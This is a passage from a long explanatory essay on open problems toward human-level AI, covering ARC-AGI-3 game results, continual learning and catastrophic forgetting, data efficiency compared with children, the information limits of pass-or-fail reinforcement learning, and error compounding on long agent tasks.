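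The foundation has good reasons for using a simple harness, though. The Decoder reports that it wants to compare every model on the same terms, and a harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving. In an early experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. OpenAI's two settings, however, contain no strategies for these games, and any developer can use them for other work, so it seems fair to credit the 99.9% to Astra and its memory system together. The memory helps within one game, but the result doesn't show that Astra can keep a skill for the next task.

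### Rules that Astra wrote for itself

In the game s5i5, Astra used its memory to record in a few characters what would otherwise take a picture of 4,096 cells. Its notes on the eighth level, published by ARC Prize, include the line "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", followed by a list that begins "14=1". "L8" is the level, the next part gives the direction the hub is facing, and the list gives the lengths of the mechanisms, so "14=1" apparently means that mechanism 14 has length 1.

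To write this, Astra had to identify which colored cells formed a single object and which of its properties mattered. It also had to find out what each control did, and it recorded which one carried out each operation. Then it could write a plan in the same shorthand: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This seems to mean extending mechanism 8 to length 3, retracting mechanism 10 to length 2, and then shortening mechanism 8 to length 1. The order may matter, since one part can block or carry another. With rules this exact, Astra can work out the result of several moves before making any of them, and the score doesn't penalize simulated moves.

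GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could see that pressing a key made a bar longer, but they had trouble turning that observation into a rule that would still work on the next level.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had made earlier models do something similar with a harness called Schema. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes how the model writes a game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The researchers reported about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That result is weaker than Astra's because the public games are easier and the researchers replayed low-scoring games with the stronger model, keeping the better score. But it suggests that models already had most of the skills they needed and didn't reliably combine them.

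Astra seems to have done this without special software. The foundation's standard prompt, published in April, tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but doesn't mention writing down rules. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from external harnesses would end up in the models, as chain of thought did. That may have happened here, although practice on similar games could also explain the shorthand.

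### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics problems require longer and deeper reasoning than the games do. FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores have little room left to rise, and because the test checks answers, a high score is weaker evidence that a model can write a complete proof.

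New theorems are better evidence that a model can reason about unfamiliar problems. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and the AI model Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs with an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so mathematicians can check them.

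These results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean the claim that language models can only repeat reasoning from their training data is no longer plausible. There is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, since OpenAI says only that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186.

### Outside closed worlds

In both the games and the proofs, the rules never change and the system can find out for certain whether it has succeeded, which helps. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a player can undo a mistake or restart the level. A new hotel manager has neither advantage. If she changes the staff schedule and two people resign, she can't go back and try a different schedule, and she may never know whether the change was the reason.

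*ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet co-wrote, argued in the spring that reasoning models can automate a subject only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback. Astra's success weakens the claim that they need prior knowledge, since the private games were new to it and required little outside knowledge. It doesn't test whether they need exact feedback, because winning a level provides it.

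Astra's results on other tests are mixed. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9. TNW also reports that it did worse than Sol on tests of banking support and scientific programming. If Astra's general reasoning had improved as much as its game scores, its index score would probably have risen more. But OpenAI reports that Astra's score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. Some of the improvement evidently carries over to useful work, but much less than one would expect from the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone.

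People who think current methods are enough can reasonably treat this problem as nearly solved. They see the remaining work as routine engineering, mainly better memory and training on a wider range of tasks. Their position still depends on Amodei being right that skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks without a checker.

People who think human-level AI needs a few more breakthroughs disagree about whether reasoning in unfamiliar situations is one of them. Khoja and Hiscott classed on-the-spot reasoning as a routine engineering problem in 2025, and results since then support their view. Hassabis also requires consistency and invention, and meeting his standard may still take a breakthrough.

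The third group has the most to reconsider, because several of its members had said that language models could not do what Astra did. Marcus now accepts that Astra can build symbolic models, but doubts that it does so reliably in open-ended situations. LeCun's remaining objection is mostly about the physical world. The case for a paradigm shift in reasoning itself is therefore much weaker than it was in 2025. It would strengthen again if models with good memory and plenty of time to think kept failing in unfamiliar settings where events are partly random, mistakes are permanent and people react to what the model does.

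## Learning from experience after training

Better memory accounted for much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, but that memory only had to last for one game, whereas a person keeps improving at a job for months. The obvious way to give a model the same ability is to keep training it while people use it, but new training damages old skills, and a network that trains for long enough gets worse at learning anything new.

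### Why new training damages old skills

Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026). This is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights can show why learning a new task makes a network forget an old one. The network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its old task is to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Weights of 1 and 1 do this. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the new output, so training changes only w₁, raising it from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would handle both tasks, but training on the new example alone can't reach them because it doesn't change w₂.

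Training on both examples in turn would find those weights. This remedy, called replay, requires developers to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Another remedy is to penalize changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Here, holding w₁ at 1 would protect the old answer but prevent the network from ever learning the new one.

Many skills in a large model share the same weights, which is why models start to lose older skills after hundreds of small updates, as Charlie O'Neill of Baseten observed. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

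### Why long-trained networks stop learning

Dohare and Hernandez-Garcia's group, which includes Richard Sutton, studied the second problem, loss of plasticity. They drew pairs from 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks did not get harder over time. Standard networks got up to 88% of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

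The same thing can happen when the task never changes. A simulated robot shaped like an ant improved at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

Part of the cause is that some of the network's units stop working. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's total is 2x − 1, where x is between 0 and 1, so its output is positive when x is above 0.5. If training changes the total to 2x − 3, it is negative for every x and the unit always outputs zero. Slightly changing the unit's weights then doesn't affect the network's answers, so training has no signal for bringing the unit back. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the research, found that up to 25% of units had stopped working after 800 tasks at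 one training setting.

Sutton's group proposed continual backpropagation, which adds a small step to ordinary training. After each update, the program revises a usefulness score, u, for every hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The program periodically resets the lowest-scoring unit, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't affect the network's output at first. Its score is then zero too, so the program exempts it from further resets for a fixed number of updates, 1,000 in one experiment. With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update, the program resets about one unit every 200 updates.

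In that experiment, a network learned 100 categories of images, five at a time. With ordinary training, it was 5% less accurate by the end than a network trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss. The method requires little extra computation but needs tuning. Dohare and colleagues combined it with a penalty on large weights in the ant experiments because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) had to redefine the usefulness score for robot controllers built from a different kind of unit.

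Sutton says the ideas behind this method can also cure catastrophic forgetting, but these experiments don't show that. In the test with 100 categories, the researchers kept training on the old categories so that they could study plasticity separately from forgetting. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the group considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks, so it is unclear how soon it would affect a frontier model that kept learning.

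### Keeping the weights fixed

Most agents avoid both problems by storing what they learn outside the weights. In a typical system, the harness saves the model's notes, searches them before each new task and puts the most relevant ones into the context window. This takes little compute, and a person can read, correct or delete a note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that lasting learning doesn't strictly require changes to a model's weights, but it also describes how outdated and conflicting notes build up as the store grows. A useful note can also rank too low in the search results for the agent to retrieve it, which has the same effect as forgetting it.

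Notes can also preserve mistakes. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 40 ordinary tasks in one continuous session. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched a phone's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the script in later tasks without checking whether the phone held more contacts. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this, and in 86.7% of runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The scripts weren't assigned at random, so harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

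A longer context window may let a model keep the full record instead of relying on notes, but it can also lower performance. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the window from 200,000 tokens to a million on coding tasks, scores fell for all three frontier models they tested, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. A much smaller window also lowered scores on another set of tasks, because the harness had to keep replacing the history with summaries that left things out. The million-token result counts against Amodei's suggestion that longer windows might be enough, although the models he has in mind would have more training on long inputs.

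Developers do seem to be able to train a model in advance to handle its own history better, even if its weights stay fixed afterwards. Froger's team trained a 30-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning inside long sessions, rewarding it for its performance on both the current task and later ones. The model practiced only on tasks for a phone assistant. On coding tasks, its score fell by 6.0 points when it worked in one long session instead of separate ones, compared with 21.9 points for a model trained on the same data one task at a time.

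### Changing some of the weights

Another approach is to change only a few weights during use. The simplest version trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The system doesn't have to search for a skill stored this way, and the skill may carry over to new cases better than a written note. But every addition requires a round of training, and a fact spread over thousands of weights is hard to find or delete. A system with many adapters also needs a reliable way to choose among them, and merging them can cause conflicts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated updates can make a temporary error permanent.

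In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems, and had it choose what to change. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened it. The model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the work may later look like a major turning point. The experiment shows that a model can make a useful, lasting change to itself without ordinary training. But the change helped the model finish its answers, which is much easier than learning an unfamiliar job, and one successful edit doesn't show that hundreds of edits would leave older skills intact.

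Some designs build fast and slow memory into the network. The slow weights hold what the model learned before release. A smaller set of fast weights changes while the model works, so information can still affect its answers after the text has left the context window. Some systems later move selected information into slower memory, in a step that researchers compare to sleep. An anonymous explainer, *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), reports that this step raised a score from 0.596 to 0.905 in one experiment, which is weak evidence for a method that would have to work for months. Fast memory has limited room, its contents are hard to inspect, and it can drift over time. Designers also have to decide which experiences to store permanently, and a wrong choice is difficult to undo.

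### Measuring whether a system learns

A system that does well on a series of tasks may have learned from the early ones, or it may have been good at them from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every problem. It has six series of problems, each with a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on the problems. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and prices in inconsistent units. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

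The normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

In the database series, a correct answer earns 1 point minus a fifteenth of a point for each exploratory query, and the maximum total is 40. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.053 with memory and 8.200 without. Without memory it fell 31.8 points short of the maximum, and memory recovered 13.853 of those points, or 43.6%.

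The table gives results for some of the 12 systems tested. Reward and gain are averages over the six series, and the reward column compares each system with GPT-5.4 without memory. Cost is the total for one run of all six series.

| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
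| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which saves and retrieves memories automatically | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory software. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little. It is less clear for Mem0, which gained as much as the full history did with the same model. The series were also short, which favors keeping the full history, because a long enough history would outgrow any context window.

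The poker series shows that winnings alone can make a strong model look better at learning than it is. With the full history available, Sonnet 4.6 won 339.9 points over 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won 76.4. But Sonnet would have won 316.7 without any memory, so experience added only 23.2 points to its total, compared with 32.9 for Gemini.

The gain measure also has a weakness, because the researchers ran each system without memory only once. In the series on fixing software bugs, ACE and Mem0 used the same model but scored 10.0 and 8.1 without memory. Some of that difference may be luck, and an unluckily low score without memory makes the gain look larger. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, also gives somewhat different figures, so small differences in rank mean little.

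In the records of one sales-forecasting run, the system went wrong by letting the latest result outweigh its data from many earlier rounds. After one round of feedback, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth from 321 to 580 in four years.

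### Tests with related and unrelated tasks

Memory can only help if earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared two kinds of task series. In the first, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the second, nothing guarantees any overlap. Results differed clearly between memory designs on the first kind, but hardly at all on the second. On the second kind, and on new tasks afterwards, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made results worse. For coding tasks, *AGENTCL* reports an accuracy of 66.7% on the first kind of series and 44.5% on the second. The tasks differ, so these figures alone don't show how much memory contributed.

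*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on tasks that are more like office work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 series of assignments for 89 professional roles, from finance to healthcare. Each series has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The agents keep their notes and files, but their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the series. Those figures include a second attempt, with feedback, at each level the agent failed. Across 17 systems, the second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

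However, an agent that learned nothing could get almost the same result. If it had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would complete all five levels in 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, of the series. It would pass about 46% of all levels, because it could not attempt the levels after a failure. The real agent may still have learned something, since later levels may be harder. Running the agent again without memory would help show how much.

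*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared how five agents performed on series of machine learning problems when they kept the same session throughout and when they started a new one for each problem. Each series had three to five problems, and the agents usually had 30 minutes for each. The researchers scored the best solution found so far at each moment and averaged the scores over the 30 minutes. On a 100-point scale, keeping the session raised this average for all five agents, by between 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Kimi K3.

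Most of this advantage disappeared by the deadline. Agents that had kept their session led by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 at the end. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better, by 7.6 points. The strongest agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly worse than with a fresh start. They may have had less room to improve because they already did well without the earlier session.

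The researchers also gave agents notes from either related or unrelated problems. Related notes improved the first solution for three of the four agents tested, but those three then made slower progress overall than they did with unrelated notes. In one case, very specific advice kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of model. Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities. Most of their comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the results for individual agents are uncertain.

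### Whether notes are enough

The main dispute is whether a model can learn through notes and a long context window, or whether its weights have to change. This is partly a disagreement about what "learning" means. *Continual Learning Exam* counts lasting changes to either the weights or the harness's memory as learning, as long as they improve later work. Sutton holds that a network that stops changing at release has stopped learning, even if it can save notes.

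Supporters of notes can cite two results as evidence of how good a system can get. In the database series, memory delivered over two-fifths of the possible improvement, and training in long sessions made a model much better at using its own history. If they are right, the remaining work is routine engineering. Developers would need to train models on longer series of tasks, teach them to check old notes before relying on them, and improve the software that stores and retrieves those notes.

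Those who think the weights must change can point out that the best average gain on *Continual Learning Bench* was only about a quarter of what was possible, and that frontier models did worse when given a million tokens of history. They can also argue that some skills, such as the video editing Patel has tried to teach his models, are hard to write down. On this view, the problem needs at least the standard breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott expect, and Sutton's design would be closer to a paradigm shift.

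The 2026 tests can't show whether changing a model's weights would work better than notes and context, because all four kept the weights fixed. They do show that notes and context fall well short of what is possible. Most tests of systems that do change weights have been narrower, such as whether a model can absorb a set of facts.

A direct test would put copies of one model into the same unfamiliar job for several months, alongside human trainees. One copy would start fresh every day, a second would keep notes, and a third would keep notes and update its weights. The second and third would have the same computing budget, and researchers would regularly retest all three on their old skills. If the second copy kept pace with the trainees, the job would not require changes to the weights, and the case for routine engineering would be strong. If the second stopped improving while the third continued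 and kept its old skills, updating the weights would matter, and researchers would have found the missing breakthrough. If both stopped well short of the trainees, the problem would be harder than either Amodei or Khoja expects.

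## Learning from as little data as people do

A model that could safely update its weights on the job would still have to learn from the data the job provides, which is roughly what one employee sees. Language models normally learn from far more. If they need that much data only for their initial training, companies can pay for it. But if trained models also need many more examples than a person does to learn something new, they will remain unable to do some jobs.

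### Measuring the gap

By adolescence, a child has heard or read on the order of 100 million words. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 33 trillion for the larger one, V4-Pro. At about three quarters of a word per token, V4-Pro's training data comes to roughly 25 trillion words, or about 250,000 times as many as the child has heard or read.

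This ratio exaggerates the gap, because V4-Pro learned much more than a child does. DeepSeek put special effort into multilingual text, scientific papers and technical reports, and few 13-year-olds could explain any of the reports. Some of the extra text therefore gave the model broader knowledge.

Children also see and touch things, and they talk to people who respond. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on a child's quantity of text, has let contestants add captioned images or feedback from a larger model. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no entry with images beat the organizers' baseline models, and no entry in the feedback track beat the entries in the main text track. This is weak evidence, since captioned images leave out most of what a child experiences. But children born blind also learn to speak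 without trillions of words, so the models' lack of senses probably doesn't explain most of the gap between them and children in learning language.

Evolution's contribution to human learning is harder to account for. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, so it can't hold a large store of facts. But it can specify how a brain develops and learns, whereas a network usually starts pretraining with random weights. If pretraining partly substitutes for evolution, it is fairer to compare a person with a model that has already been pretrained.

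Models do much better in that comparison. A frontier model can often continue a new pattern after seeing a few examples in its context window, and GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline. But a model needs a lot of data to acquire this ability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite research showing that the internal mechanism behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 20 to 40 times the amount a child receives. They concluded that BabyLM's limits were too low for the ability to emerge robustly.

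### Training on a child's share of text

BabyLM's main track allows 100 million words of text and a smaller track allows 10 million. Since 2025, a model may go through its text only about ten times. The organizers added this limit partly because entries that used more computing power had done better in 2024, and partly because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

Models can learn grammar from relatively little data. The BLiMP test presents pairs of sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and a model passes if it gives the correct one the higher probability. In 2025, some entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. By May 2026, the best English score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust rules of language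 from the amount of text a person encounters, though not yet in the way people do.

The same models are much weaker at understanding, and still trailed both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also highlight a study by Askari and others, in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gets about 50%, the best score in the 100-million-word track was 59.54% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared in September.

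Progress has also been slow. In 2025, no new entry in the main track beat the previous year's winning design on language tasks. The best version of that design scored 63.0, and the new winner scored 58.4.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word track on September 8, 2026. An AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out the research. It first condensed some passages to make room for other material. Later, it hid more of the clues near each missing word during training, so that the model would have to learn to use earlier parts of the passage. For example, if a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box and later mentions where the key is, a model that can guess the missing word from its neighbors doesn't have to learn to look back for the move.

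The model averaged 42.25 over nine tests, compared with 41.80 for the best model from another team. Hiding the clues and the other changes made at that stage had together added only 0.23 points. The leading models in this track scored between 36.1% and 40.7% on everyday physical common sense, where random guessing would score 37.5%. Better training methods have so far done little to make up for having less text.

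### When human text runs short

Frontier developers have more computing power than text to use it on, which is the opposite of the problem BabyLM's contestants face. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by 3% and the compute used for pretraining quadruples. Under the corrected scaling law, four times the compute requires about twice the data. After five years at these rates, pretraining would need about 30 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16%.

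The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Research summarized in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, but that the benefit then fades quickly. Eventually the model overfits, meaning it learns the quirks of its particular examples and gets worse at predicting anything else.

Kim and colleagues looked for ways to delay this by training models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. They increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero so that the model relies less on patterns with little support in the data. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. They also trained several models from different random starts and combined their predictions. Combining three models with 300 million weights each gave better results than the estimated limit for a single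 model of any size.

The researchers estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two methods used together. That figure assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models, but a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the gain from combining them.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, training a model with 1.8 billion weights on only 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text, trained each new copy partly to match the one before, and combined the copies' predictions. After 960 passes in total, the combined predictions were as good as a simple baseline would achieve with about 12.9 times as much text. The factor was already about 12 after 256 passes.

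Nobody has shown such gains at the size of a frontier model. Even if V4-Pro could have learned as much from a thirteenth of its data, it would have needed nearly 20,000 times as much as a child does. Training time may be another limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the best results can take an impractical number of updates. Each update starts from the result of the last one, so adding chips can't keep reducing the training time indefinitely.

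Developers can also use models to write new training data. Latent Space traces this from 2022, when models began writing their own instructions and examples of reasoning, to systems in 2024 that generated tasks and judged their own answers. Sutton and Javed oppose such synthetic data because they think no simulator can match the complexity of the world. A model that writes a guide to running hotels, for instance, can only rearrange what it has already learned about hotels, including its errors. Training on the guide would reinforce those errors without any feedback from real guests to correct them.

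Some theoretical work supports this worry, predicting that models trained repeatedly on their own output will get worse. Mandal and colleagues point to many experiments with the opposite result, including their own. After "she poured the tea into the", the original text might continue with "cup", but an earlier copy of the model also gives some probability to "mug" and "pot". A new copy that learns from all these probabilities learns more from each sentence, without receiving any new facts about tea.

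A checker can supply new information. If a model writes a thousand programs and 40 pass their tests, the results are information the model didn't reliably have. Sutton's objection is therefore weak for mathematics and code, but strong for subjects where nothing outside the model checks what it writes. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered mass-produced automatic text out of its web data.

### Why pass-or-fail training needs so many attempts

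Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't need more human text, but each attempt teaches the model very little. If the model learns only whether it passed, the average information per attempt, in bits, is at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of passing. A model that passes half the time gets one bit, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At a 10% pass rate, a success is surprising and carries 3.3 bits, but each of the much more common failures carries only 0.15. The average is about 0.47.

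| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88,000 |

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits of new information, so 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, while a reasoning attempt of the same length provides at most one. Ord guessed that a model might write a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. Pretraining on that much text would provide around a million times as much information as the attempt. An agent that received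 only a pass or fail on month-long projects would get at most 12 bits a year.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also uses OpenAI's published results to estimate how much more reinforcement learning further progress would take. Matching the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is twice as many powers of ten. An online version, *How well does RL scale*, extends this to whole generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and other researchers estimate that a similar gain from longer answers would take about 1,000 times more compute. Doubling the powers of ten in that estimate gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning for one such step.

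Ord thinks companies could afford the early gains only because they started from so little reinforcement learning. But his estimate depends on a few results from o1 and o3 and on a rough conversion between three kinds of compute, so the exact factor is very uncertain.

One reply is that the model is pretrained before reinforcement learning begins. In Patel's example, a network with random weights tries to complete "The sky is". With only pass-or-fail feedback, it might need on the order of 100,000 guesses to find "blue", whereas pretraining supplies the answer immediately. A pretrained model already passes many tasks often enough to learn from the results, and developers can keep the pass rate near 50% by making tasks harder as the model improves. This would also explain why reinforcement learning often seems to strengthen skills a model already has.

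Developers could also give more feedback per attempt, for example by awarding partial credit or rewarding sound early steps in an attempt that later goes wrong. Ord accepts that this could help, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a detailed score. Patel notes that DeepSeek had trouble getting the scoring of intermediate steps to work for language models.

Both also acknowledge that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment, yet much of pretraining goes toward learning that kind of wording.

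Progress since then doesn't fit a simple reading of Ord's estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that the length of tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every three and a half months, twice as fast as before 2024. It attributed the speedup to reinforcement learning, which had used only a fraction of training compute, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as that fraction grew. By November, METR instead estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Companies may have found ways to get more from each attempt, but they publish too little for outsiders to check.

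Ord's concern about breadth has held up better. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at Go or individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill in the subjects developers choose and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. Astra improved hugely on unfamiliar games but hardly at all on a broad index, which is consistent with his expectation.

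One reason, Patel suggests, is that shortcuts that suit one type of problem turn up often among a model's attempts, so training reinforces them. A more general way of thinking may hardly ever turn up, so training would rarely reinforce it.

People learn much more from each experience than models do. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns little from the failure itself but a lot from years of watching customers and employees. Researchers don't yet know how best to make a model learn as much from what it observes along the way.

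### An expense or an obstacle

Poor data efficiency rules out AGI under Chollet's definition, but under OpenAI's it matters only if it stops AI from doing most valuable work.

The best argument that AI's need for more data than people is only an expense is that a trained model is cheap to copy. Each medical student has to be taught from the beginning, but a model that needed a thousand times as many cases could still cost less per patient than a human doctor. This argument holds wherever developers can collect or generate enough examples, and it supports Amodei's view that the gap with people matters little.

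Buying more training examples fails where the examples don't exist. Patel's biologist learns how one laboratory prepares its slides, and nobody could produce a million examples of that laboratory's habits within a week. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the same point about robots, which people can learn to operate by remote control with little practice. If a finished model can learn such things from its context window, its expensive pretraining is no obstacle. Astra's success on games is encouraging, but on *Continual Learning Bench*, models achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience.

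Researchers could directly compare how much data models and people need by teaching both of them invented skills, such as applying the grammar of a made-up language or the accounting rules of a fictional company. They would give models and human beginners the same examples, a few at a time, and count how many each needs to reach the same standard. They would also have to vary how much the skills differ from anything in the training data, because a model may learn a new grammar quickly only after seeing hundreds of others.

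If models needed about as many examples as people to learn even the most unusual skills, data efficiency would be mainly a matter of cost. If they needed a hundred times as many, and newer models did no better, AI would be shut out of work that offers only a few examples a week, which would support Sutskever's view that poor generalization is the basic problem. Training longer on the same text might not fix that problem, because Kim's and Mandal's methods mostly improve what a model gets from pretraining. Neither study tested how quickly the finished model learns a new job.

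## Working reliably on long tasks

An agent can have every skill that a job requires and still fail at it, because a long task has many steps at which it can go wrong. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 is about 0.004%. Researchers call this compounding error. If the calculation were right, even a much better model would be very unlikely to run a project for months without failing.

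But the calculation treats every mistake as fatal, and many can be fixed. A programmer who mistypes a name, for example, gets an error message and corrects it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and it gets through 100 steps 90% of the time. An agent that made five times as many mistakes but repaired 98% of them would do just as well. On long tasks, good checking can therefore matter more than getting each step right the first time.

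Checking works best when mistakes show up quickly and the agent can undo them. When a software test fails, the agent learns of the bug right away and can fix it. But it can't take back an email to the wrong customer, and a false assumption in its notes may look like an established fact days later. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, researchers can't predict performance on long tasks just by multiplying the error rates of individual steps. They have to test agents on long tasks.

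### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. The shortest take a person a few seconds. Another takes about eight hours and involves speeding up a program for testing stock trades without losing any of its functions (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

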